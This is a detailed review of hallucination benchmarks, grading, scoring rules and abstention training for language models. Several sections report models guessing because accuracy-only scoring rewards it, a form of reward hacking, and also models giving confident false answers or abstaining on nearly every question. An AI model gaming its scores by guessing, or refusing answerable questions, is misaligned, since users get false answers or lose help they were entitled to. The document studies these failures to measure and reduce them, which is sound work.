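The simplest way to grade an answer is to have a program search it for the exact text of the reference answer. Such a program would reject "24 June 1896" if the reference were "June 24, 1896". The Jais team found that rigid methods of extracting an answer were especially unsuitable for models that reason at length, because these models may state the answer anywhere in the reply. Most tests now use a language model as the grader, which can recognise the same answer in different words.

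Model graders also make mistakes. Haas and colleagues had SimpleQA's grader mark the same answers ten times, at a high temperature to bring out its uncertainty, and read the answers whose grades varied most. The grader had trouble with approximate numbers, hedges, and correct answers that included extra information.

One question was how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department, and the reference answer is seven. A model replied that the series does not state the exact number. That reply looks like an abstention because it gives no number, but it also contains a claim about the series that is false if the reference answer is right. Whether the grader marks it as an abstention or an error does not affect accuracy, but it changes the hallucination rate and the net score.

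Haas and colleagues rewrote the grading instructions to cover ambiguous replies. If a reply lists several possible answers without committing to one, the grader now treats it as an abstention, so a model can't gain by naming every candidate. A reply that hedges but settles on one wrong answer still counts as wrong.

The grading instructions can also contain errors. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues published in 2025 require numbers to be correct to the last significant figure, but they give 1.75 as a correct answer for a height of 1.73 metres. SimpleQA Verified uses the same example and accepts only answers from 1.72 to 1.74.

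Changing the grader seems to have little effect on the overall ranking. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several of its tests to a newer grading model in August, most models' scores on its index changed by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. But the index combines many tests, so a larger change in a single test could be hard to see.

### Contamination

A closed-book test is meant to measure what a model learned in training, so the test is still valid if the training text contains the facts. But if the training text also contains the test questions with their answers, a model can memorise those answers without getting better at recalling other facts, and its score will overstate how well it recalls facts in general.

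The usual protection is to keep questions secret. Google publishes half of the questions in the parametric part of FACTS and keeps the other half private. Artificial Analysis published only 10% of its original set and dropped those questions in version 1.1. It also compares scores on the public and private questions. Across 86 models in October 2026, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average.

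This comparison shows that the two sets were about equally hard at the start. It is not yet a good test for contamination, because the public questions were new and models had hardly had a chance to train on them. If models later do much better on the public questions than on the other set, contamination will be the likely reason.

### Long answers

Chatbots often write several paragraphs, but the SimpleQA paper left open whether a model that does well on short answers also does well on long ones. An answer with more claims is more likely to contain an error. If each of 20 claims has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the answer has only a 36% chance of being free of errors.

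Graders can instead split the answer into single claims, as Farquhar and colleagues did with GPT-4's biographies. The sentence "Robin Williams was an American actor, born in Chicago in 1951, who had three children" contains five: his nationality, his occupation, his birthplace, his year of birth and the number of his children. If a model wrote "Boston" instead of "Chicago", it would get four out of five right. One such method, FActScore, published in 2023, splits a text into "atomic facts" and calculates the share that the evidence supports, according to *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

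That share takes no account of what the answer leaves out. A model could get full marks with a single safe claim, such as that Williams was an actor. Robertson and colleagues avoid this problem by asking for particular facts. Their test, KGHaluBench, generates new questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts about people, places and things, and grades the answers in several steps:

1. It picks a random entry and three facts recorded about it.
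2. It asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes those facts, such as Williams's occupation, place of birth and children.
3. A small language model checks whether the reply is an abstention.
4. A program compares the reply with a description of the subject. If they have too little in common, the whole reply counts as a hallucination.
5. If the reply passes, a classifier and a language model check whether it states each of the three facts correctly.

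The researchers tested 25 models. The larger models usually wrote about the right subject but still got details wrong. GPT-5 abstained on 10% of the questions, and only 8% of its other replies failed the comparison in step 4. In the replies that passed, it missed 24% of the facts. About 40% of the replies from the larger commercial models got exactly one of three facts wrong. Such a reply may be more misleading than one that is wrong throughout, because the parts a reader can check are true.

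Two small models show how abstaining affects the hallucination rate. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each wrote about the right subject for 38.8% of the questions. Llama abstained on 31% and hallucinated on 30%, while Gemma abstained on less than 3% and hallucinated on 59%.

KGHaluBench counts a fact as incorrect if the reply leaves it out, so its figures for wrong facts include omissions that mislead nobody. It gives one point for each correct fact and one for an abstention. A reply with one true fact and two false ones therefore scores the same as "I don't know". It checks only three facts, so a false claim elsewhere in the 200-word reply can go unnoticed. The automatic checks matched human judgments in only 79% of cases for the comparison with the description and 88% for single facts.

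The image section of FACTS uses another method, which would also suit long answers to closed-book questions. For each question, people list the relevant facts and mark the essential ones. An answer counts as accurate if it includes the essential facts and contradicts neither the list nor common knowledge. Gemini 2.5 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68% of answers against 60%), but GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often (65% against 59%). Contradictions are hard to grade automatically. Human annotators agreed with only 63% of those the grading model flagged.

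### From test scores to everyday questions

The error rates on these tests are weak evidence of how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to questions of a different difficulty. Their questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from Britain and the United States. The models are also instructed to admit ignorance. Few people start a conversation with that instruction, and models might guess more without it.

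Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports on Humanity's First Exam, a new test from Google DeepMind that measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The best model scored 92.4%. The standard is strict, because a model with a 99% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right 100 times in a row only 37% of the time. A model can therefore score below 100% even if it rarely gives a wrong answer. The test also differs from the others by including simple arithmetic as well as factual questions.

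A chatbot's overall error rate depends on the mix of questions it receives. Suppose 95% of someone's questions are easy and a model answers 1% of them falsely, while the other 5% are as hard as those in AA-Omniscience, where it gives a false answer 22% of the time. The model would then answer about 2% of all the questions falsely, and more than half of those false answers would be to the hard questions. The benchmarks provide an estimate for the 22%, but the 5% depends on what people ask. Audits of chatbots on news, health and elections come closer to reflecting that.

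## Whether scoring rules teach models to guess

A test that reports only accuracy gives an abstention and a false answer the same score, zero. In September 2025, OpenAI argued that this is a large part of the reason why models still make up answers after the training meant to prevent it. Kalai and colleagues published a revised version of the argument in *Nature* in April 2026. It has three steps:

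1. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess never scores worse than an abstention.
2. Developers rely on such scores when they choose which models and methods to adopt.
3. Development therefore favours models that guess.

OpenAI argues that another specialised hallucination test would have little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing, and that the main tests therefore need new scoring.

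### The first step is arithmetic

When only accuracy counts, even a blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point, and an abstention is worth nothing.

Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response, whatever a test-taker believes about the answer key. The key must accept at least one answer, and the number of plausible answers is finite, so at least one of them has some chance of being right, while an abstention has none.

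This fact about scores is relevant to how models behave only if something pushes models towards higher scores.

### Do scores steer development?

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests from four leaderboards. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gave little. In WildBench, a language model rates replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user may get a 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors may get a 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a reply containing a hallucination.

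Another of the tests, Humanity's Last Exam, has 2,500 difficult questions and reports a calibration error alongside accuracy. This doesn't solve the problem either, because a model that answered every question falsely would have a perfect calibration score if it stated 0% confidence each time.

The survey is good evidence that the most visible tests rewarded guessing, but the evidence that these scores determine what developers build is weaker. Google and OpenAI publish their models' results on many of the same tests, which shows that they care about the scores. Kalai and colleagues state, without citing a source, that developers in effect optimise scores when they select data, architectures and algorithms. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so they may know this first-hand, but outsiders can't check it.

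Their main example compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with no instruction about guessing and then with an instruction never to abstain.

| Model | Instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

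Without the instruction, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave almost four times as many false answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini had slightly higher accuracy. GPT-5-mini had also been choosing fairly well which questions to answer. About 43% of its answers without the instruction were right. If those answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the answers the instruction added were right.

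The comparison shows that accuracy can favour the less reliable model, but not that accuracy determined developers' decisions. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini, even though GPT-5-mini was less accurate on this test. Developers can evidently accept a slightly lower score in return for far fewer errors. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that Kalai and colleagues name both a model's inability to retrieve a fact and the reward for answering instead of abstaining as causes of hallucination, but don't separate the two experimentally.

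Training provides more direct evidence, because rewards change the model's parameters. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained copies of a small Qwen model on logic puzzles and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a one-point penalty, it abstained on many of the hard puzzles and its errors fell below 2%. Right-or-wrong rewards can therefore teach a model to guess, at least on puzzles. Leaderboards influence models less directly, through developers' choices, and no comparable experiment has measured their effect.

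*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects this approach, arguing that incentives can change only the style of a model's output because the model only computes the next token and never chooses between answering and withholding an answer. But "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and training or instructions can make it more or less probable. For someone worried about false answers, the difference between "I don't know" and a made-up date is more than style. A single instruction cut GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63.2% to 1.5%.

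### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, familiar from school exams. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, which they call an open rubric. Under a closed rubric, the model answers without knowing how large the penalty for an error is.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

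p × 1 − (1 − p) × L = p(1 + L) − L

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means when

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 3 for a wrong answer, the threshold is 75%. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. With a 70% chance it should abstain, because answering would lose 0.2 points on average. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, and the model should always guess.

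The rubric can also reward abstaining instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model should again answer only when its chance of being right is above 75%. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 gives the earlier scale of 1 for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Kalai and colleagues mostly used the reward version because they found it simpler to understand.

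*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule. The paper notes that the rule gives a model an incentive to answer only when its chance of being right is above the threshold, but doesn't ensure that the model can estimate that chance accurately.

### The SimpleQA experiment

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether open rubrics would make developers more likely to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The method, a consistency check, has the model answer each question twice, independently, and then judge whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it abstains. The check works because made-up answers tend to vary, like the three birthdays that a chatbot gave for Kalai.

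The table shows each score without the check and then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Net score, no rubric | Accuracy, rubric with L = 0 | Net score, rubric with L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 43 → 52 | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 5 → 28 | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 2 → 21 | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 7 → 14 | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

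Without a rubric, the check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But the check also prevented many false answers. The share of questions answered wrongly (accuracy minus net score) fell from 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 30% to 20% for Claude.

With a rubric, the check improved every score, even accuracy. The accuracy gain is less impressive than it looks, because when the rubric didn't allow abstaining, Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a procedure in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The check also improved the net score when the questions didn't mention a penalty. The penalty is therefore what makes the check worth adopting, whether or not the questions mention it.

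Even without the check, stating the penalty raised Grok 4's net score from 2 to 22 and GPT-5's from 5 to 18, presumably because the models withheld more of their doubtful answers.

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. At L = 3, scores ranged from −0.05 points per question for Gemini to −0.31 for GPT-5. At L = 9, they ranged from −1.01 for Claude to −1.50 for Gemini. Claude must have answered at least 11% of the questions wrongly to score −1.01, although the rubric's instructions were to abstain unless it had a 90% chance of being right.

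Faulty reference answers probably explain some of this. Haas and colleagues removed 12% of questions for conflicting sources. But if a model answered every question truthfully and the grader wrongly rejected 12% of its answers, the model would still score about −0.2 at L = 9, far better than −1.01.

### Small models and the threshold

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, applied the same rubric to much smaller models with public parameters. The main test used short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA and four families of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of later training.

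With a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of the questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only their answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. But raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which increased the penalty for errors, lowered abstention by only 0.8 percentage points with this line and by 5.5 points without it.

Some individual decisions were also inconsistent. A model that follows the rule should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one, but the released version of OLMo 3 7B did this on 40% of the questions.

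The models could have failed because they didn't know their chance of being right. To test this, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. If the stated probability is 80%, for example, the model should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. On a scale from 0 (no response to the threshold) to 1 (perfect compliance), the models averaged 0.037.

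A high abstention rate can therefore make a model seem more cautious than it is. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, with a threshold of 0.75, OLMo 3 7B abstained 88% of the time, but all 24 answers it gave were wrong.

The test could hardly show a further rise in abstention, because the added line had already raised it to 93% at the lowest threshold. Moon also tried eight other models with up to 32 billion parameters, some of which abstained much less. Their abstention rates still changed by only −0.6 to +4.8 points between thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9.

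### What makes a model abstain

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) had more success with a longer prompt. They asked the model to state its confidence, told it the points for each outcome, and added five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. On PopQA, GPT-5 mini with no special instructions answered 97% of the questions, and 53% of its answers were false. With the full prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were false.

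Zong and colleagues asked the model for a best guess whenever it abstained, to check whether it would have answered correctly. The prompt stopped 64% of the false answers and let through 81% of the true ones. The full prompt separated true from false answers better than the simpler versions did in 14 of 15 combinations of model and question set. However, GPT-5 mini did slightly better when the researchers ranked its answers by stated confidence and dropped the lowest, so the points and principles are not always needed.

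They also changed the points, in a version of the prompt without the principles. At first, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4, and 42% of the model's answers were false. Raising the penalty to 100 points left this share almost unchanged, although the model should then have answered only when more than 99% sure. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 points cut the share to 28.5%. But with that reward the model should never have answered, and it still gave about two thirds of the answers it would have got right.

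GPT-5 mini was clearly not maximising its score. The mention of a reward for abstaining seems to have worked mainly as a hint that abstaining was welcome. Moon similarly concludes from the I-CALM results that whether a prompt rewards abstention matters more than how much. In Moon's own test, models abstained 55% of the time when told to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, with no threshold, compared with 20% with the rubric alone. Such a hint can also make a model abstain too often. When Zong and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" if uncertain, it answered only 0.2% of the questions.

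### Why small and frontier models may differ

Moon's results are compatible with the SimpleQA experiment, in which larger models abstained more as the threshold rose. Frontier models may estimate their own chance of being right more accurately. They also usually reason before they answer, so they can compare that estimate with the threshold, whereas most of Moon's models answered directly. In three model families, Moon found that the larger model responded more to the threshold when the prompt supplied the probability. But a model that responds to supplied probabilities may still barely adjust on its own answers. Qwen3-14B responded fairly well to supplied probabilities, yet it abstained only 3.4 points more on its own answers when the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

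Size can't be the whole explanation, because other studies of large models got different results. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 frontier models that they would lose between 1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. On school mathematics, medical exams and graduate-level science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even though more than 10% of their answers were wrong. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that abstention rates on Humanity's Last Exam changed little as the penalty rose from 0 to 100. The models' stated confidence was often informative, but they mostly didn't use it to decide when to abstain.

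*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) used multiple-choice questions with a range of payoffs. At one end, a right answer earned 8 points and a wrong one lost 1. At the other, a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. According to Moon's summary, frontier models declined to answer more often as the penalty grew, but not consistently enough to maximise their score. They did better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and calculating the expected score.

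The differences may also arise because the rubric in the SimpleQA experiment stated the threshold as a probability, while a model given only a 100-point penalty for errors has to work out that it needs to be 99% sure. Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with penalties, but only in a small trial. The studies also used different models and kinds of questions, and nobody has varied these one at a time.

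A stated penalty can have a large effect on newer models, at least outside closed-book question answering. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models engineering problems, some with physically impossible designs. After they announced a 9-point penalty for errors, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected all 18 impossible spinning disks, up from five, and did not reject any valid ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, wrongly rejected 16 of 20 valid beams. Yang and Wang tried only one penalty, so their experiment can't show whether the models would adjust to a different one.

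### What a stated penalty leaves out

People who ask a chatbot a question almost never say how bad an error would be for them, so Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that closed rubrics are closer to real use. A model could learn to follow every stated threshold and still guess when someone simply asks what PGGB stands for. OpenAI's published guidance for its models ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but without specifying by how much, so it gives no default threshold.

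Errors also differ in severity. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. Overestimating the lift's limit is also more dangerous than underestimating it. A single penalty treats all these errors alike. Test designers could give each question its own penalty and require the model to estimate the stakes, but they would first have to agree on how harmful each error is.

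Hedged answers don't fit the scheme either. A model that is 60% sure of a date must abstain when the threshold is 75%, even though "I would guess 1962, but please check" might be more useful to the person asking. Kalai and colleagues suggest that later tests also cover hedged answers.

### Have the leaderboards changed?

The main scoreboards seem to have changed little. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) reviewed four dominant benchmarks and found that none gave credit for abstaining. The Open LLM Leaderboard, which was in the 2025 survey, has stopped updating. SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but companies often report only accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example.

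Scoring has changed more elsewhere. Anthropic used the net score in its 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. The small part of Artificial Analysis's overall index that depends on AA-Omniscience already discourages wild guessing. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and 100 wrong, one more guess would raise its expected index score only if that guess had at least about a 65% chance of being right.

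## Teaching a system to say it does not know

An open rubric sets the confidence threshold above which a model should answer rather than abstain, but the model still has to estimate the chance that its answer is right. If those estimates are poor, no threshold will separate right answers from wrong ones, and even good estimates lead to too many errors or too many refusals when the threshold doesn't suit the user.

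A developer can train the answering model to decide when to say it does not know, or let the model answer every question and use a separate program to filter out the doubtful answers.

### Coverage and selective risk

Lowering the threshold raises coverage, the share of questions answered, and usually also selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* combines the two in a score called utility. With a threshold of τ, a right answer earns 1 − τ points, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention earns nothing. The average per question is

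utility = coverage × (1 − selective risk − τ)

Suppose the threshold is 0.75 and a system answers 400 of 1,000 questions, 60 of them wrongly. Its coverage is 40% and its selective risk is 15%, so its utility is 0.4 × (1 − 0.15 − 0.75) = 0.04. If it answers 700 questions and gets 210 wrong, its utility is 0.7 × (1 − 0.30 − 0.75) = −0.035, which is worse than abstaining every time. Half of the 300 extra answers were wrong, although the threshold was set at a 75% chance of being right.

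A low error rate alone doesn't show that a system is good at choosing which questions to answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, imagine one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The second model might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. They therefore compare systems' selective risk at the same coverage.

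A filter needs confidence estimates that rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% by chance. The estimates also need to be calibrated, or a 75% threshold won't correspond to a 75% chance of being right.

### Where the estimate comes from

The estimate that needs the least computation uses the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36. Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers usually take the geometric mean per token, here about 0.71. But these probabilities apply to the wording of an answer, so a model that always gives the same date, half the time as "24 June" and half as "June 24", will give each version a low probability.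 Conversely, answers with similar wording can contradict each other, as Li and Du (2026) point out in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*.

Another method, P(True), puts the question and the proposed answer back to the model and asks whether the answer is true. A program then compares the scores of "True" and "False" as the next token:

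P(True) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of "True" − score of "False"))

A difference of 2 gives a probability of 88%. But the judgment comes from the same parameters as the answer, so a model that has learned a falsehood will probably also rate it as true. The probabilities can also be much too high. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* used them unadjusted to filter the answers of Qwen3-14B, with thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85. The filter let through answers to 71% of TriviaQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Developers can correct this by using questions with known answers to fit a curve that converts the scores into realistic probabilities.

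Another method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, which works even with commercial chatbots that hide their token scores. However, the percentage is itself generated text and may not match how often the model is right. A 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was often too high and that the benefits of different ways of asking for it varied.

Other methods ask the same question several times and look for disagreement. SelfCheckGPT, from 2023, compares a passage with other passages that the model generates independently, without consulting any outside source. Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, works as follows:

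1. The model answers the question several times, at a temperature that allows the answers to vary.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "24 June" and "June 24" count as one.
3. A program calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

Ten different birthdays in ten attempts give an entropy of 2.3, an eight-to-two split gives 0.5, and ten identical birthdays give zero. The method takes several times as much computation as a single answer, and it depends on grouping the answers correctly. Li and Du note that the usual procedure assigns each answer to one group in turn, so the results can depend on the order of the answers. They let answers belong partly to several groups instead.

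A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to predict whether its answer is right. Researchers ask the model questions with known answers, record its internal state at the end of each response, and train the probe to tell right responses from wrong ones. A trained probe adds almost no computation, but the method requires labelled answers and access to the model's internals. A probe may also learn something peculiar to its training questions and do worse on others.

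### Falsehoods that a model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong date every time, its semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when the model gives the same correct answer every time. No threshold on agreement can therefore reject the wrong date and keep the correct answer. The consistency check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA has the same limitation.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They classed an error as self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They tested how well different estimates separated right answers from self-consistent errors, and from errors that varied. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, TriviaQA and SciQ (science questions).

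| Source of confidence | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| P(True) | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Probe, tested on the set it was trained on | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| Probe, tested on the other set | 86–92% | 69–79% |

Semantic entropy collapsed because of how the researchers chose the errors. The results for P(True) and the probes are more informative, because the definition did not require these methods to do worse.

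Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but on SciQ they made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Checking whether a model's answers agree would therefore miss a larger share of the larger models' errors. Tan and colleagues suggest that common misconceptions in the training text may cause self-consistent errors, which would make some of them imitative falsehoods, but they did not test this.

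A second model can help detect these errors because it often makes different ones. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues fed one model's answers to another, trained a probe on the second model's internal state, and combined it with the first model's probe. This raised the AUROC for self-consistent errors to 81–93% when they trained and tested on the same set. A misconception that both models have learned would still be hard to detect.

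### Training the model to abstain

The early approach was to show the model examples of saying it doesn't know. In R-Tuning (2024), developers find training questions that the model can't answer, replace the answers with "I don't know", and train the model on the result. For their version in *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) sampled 256 answers to each question and relabelled the question "I don't know" if none was right.

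The labels describe what the model knew before this training, so they may be inaccurate afterwards. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), earlier research found that abstention learned this way transfers poorly to new subjects and models, and that further fine-tuning can erode it.

TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model responds to each question several times, and training makes the responses with above-average rewards more probable. If two of four responses are wrong and two are abstentions, the average reward is −0.5, so the abstentions become more probable. If abstentions also earned −1, all four responses would score the same and the model would learn nothing from them. If two of the four are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is 0.25, so the abstention becomes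 less probable. The same rewards can therefore encourage abstaining on hard questions and discourage it on easy ones.

Wei and colleagues' most prominent results are for open-book answering. Each closed-book result below is a share of all questions, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B right | Llama 3.1 8B wrong | Qwen2.5-7B right | Qwen2.5-7B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
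| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| Separate reward for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

The separate reward cut Llama's false answers by more than half and reduced its right answers by only about one per hundred questions. But about 40% of the answers each model still gave were wrong.

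This kind of training can also lead a model to abstain on everything. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that early in training, many questions produce only wrong answers and abstentions. On those questions, abstaining always looks better than answering, so the model may stop answering altogether before it has learned to answer more questions. In one run, Llama 3.1 8B came to abstain on every question, so every response earned the same reward and learning stopped.

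KARL rewards a model for abstaining only when none of its sampled answers is right, and penalises abstaining otherwise. In a first stage, half of the training questions use a plain right-or-wrong reward so that the model keeps trying to answer. On Natural Questions, KARL raised Llama's accuracy from 38.7% to 42.7% and cut its wrong answers from 55.3% to 16.7% of all questions. With TruthRL's rewards, the same model got 34.9% right and 11.5% wrong.

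KARL's result is better for someone who wants more answers, but it doesn't show that the model is better at choosing which questions to answer. About 28% of the KARL model's answers were wrong, compared with 25% of the TruthRL model's, and the two models answered different shares of the questions. KARL's rule can also encourage guessing, since it treats abstaining as a mistake if even one answer in the sample is correct by luck. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search the web, uses a more gradual rule. The basic reward for abstaining is 1 − p, where p is the model's estimated chance of success, so answering earns a higher reward on average only when p is above 50%.

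Even a reward that scores abstentions and right answers equally can teach a model to abstain without making it abstain every time. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), both earned one point and a wrong answer earned none, so abstaining on every question would have earned the maximum reward. Qwen3-8B nevertheless abstained on only 55.2% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms. The paper attributes this to the model making the smallest change in behaviour that earns a high reward, which is to keep its confident right answers and abstain on the rest.

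It is unclear how well developers can control how often a model abstains. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward for abstaining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and errors. But when Zhang and colleagues trained models with TruthRL and abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage varied by less than five percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and question set. Retraining with a different reward may therefore not make a model more cautious.

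### Filtering the answers instead

Training a model to abstain may make it better at recognising its errors, or just better at answering. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects by tracking what happened to each question. Suppose a model gets 500 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a filter withholds 400 answers, of which 340 are wrong. That leaves 160 errors among 600 answers, a selective risk of 27%. If training had also corrected 30 of the remaining errors, the risk would be 22%, even though the filter was no better at choosing which answers to withhold.

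The original models had wrongly answered an average of 84.3% of the questions on which the TruthRL models abstained. When a filter based on semantic entropy was applied to the original models, with the same share of questions answered, 84.6% of the answers it withheld were wrong. For a filter based on token probabilities, the figure was only 59.5%. The TruthRL models' advantage over the semantic entropy filter therefore came from better answers to the questions they did answer.

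Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only to answer correctly and added a filter afterwards. With a probe as the filter, selective risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL at the same coverage, and 8.1 points lower than with R-Tuning. On Qwen3-8B, which thinks before answering, risk was 5 points lower than with TruthRL, but on the other two models it was 0.3 points higher. The filter's main advantage is that its threshold can be changed at any time, so one model can serve both low-stakes uses, such as a pub quiz, and high-stakes ones, such as a hospital.

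Right-or-wrong rewards are less of a problem when a filter screens the answers, because it can catch the guesses these rewards encourage. But the rewards can also damage the signals a filter relies on. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy training often made token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers. A probe retrained on the resulting model was less affected.

### The Terven study

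*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven and colleagues, October 2026) compares both approaches using Qwen3-14B with thinking switched off. For the filter, the model gave four answers to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions. The researchers then trained a copy with a small set of added parameters, the selector, to judge whether an answer was right, given the question and the answer. They calibrated its probabilities on 500 other questions. The baseline was the original model's P(True), calibrated on the same 500.

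They also trained four versions of the model by reinforcement learning, with three runs each. The test used 2,000 new TriviaQA questions and 500 from NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions without the documents. The results are averages over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, except for selective risk, which is calculated by pooling all the answers given.

| Method | TriviaQA coverage | TriviaQA risk | TriviaQA utility | NQ-Open coverage | NQ-Open risk | NQ-Open utility |
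|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt stating the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.1412 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.2786 |
| Best reinforcement-learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.0091 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.0225 |
| Calibrated P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.0242 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.0308 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.0425 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.0120 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

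On TriviaQA, the selector answered 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the P(True) filter, and 14.5% of its answers were wrong, compared with 23.0%. At a threshold of 0.65, both systems answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector reduced the share of wrong answers from 23.0% to 16.2%. Almost all of the extra coverage came from the stricter threshold of 0.85, where the P(True) filter let through only two answers out of 2,000, while the selector answered 20.9% of the questions and got 11.3% of those wrong.

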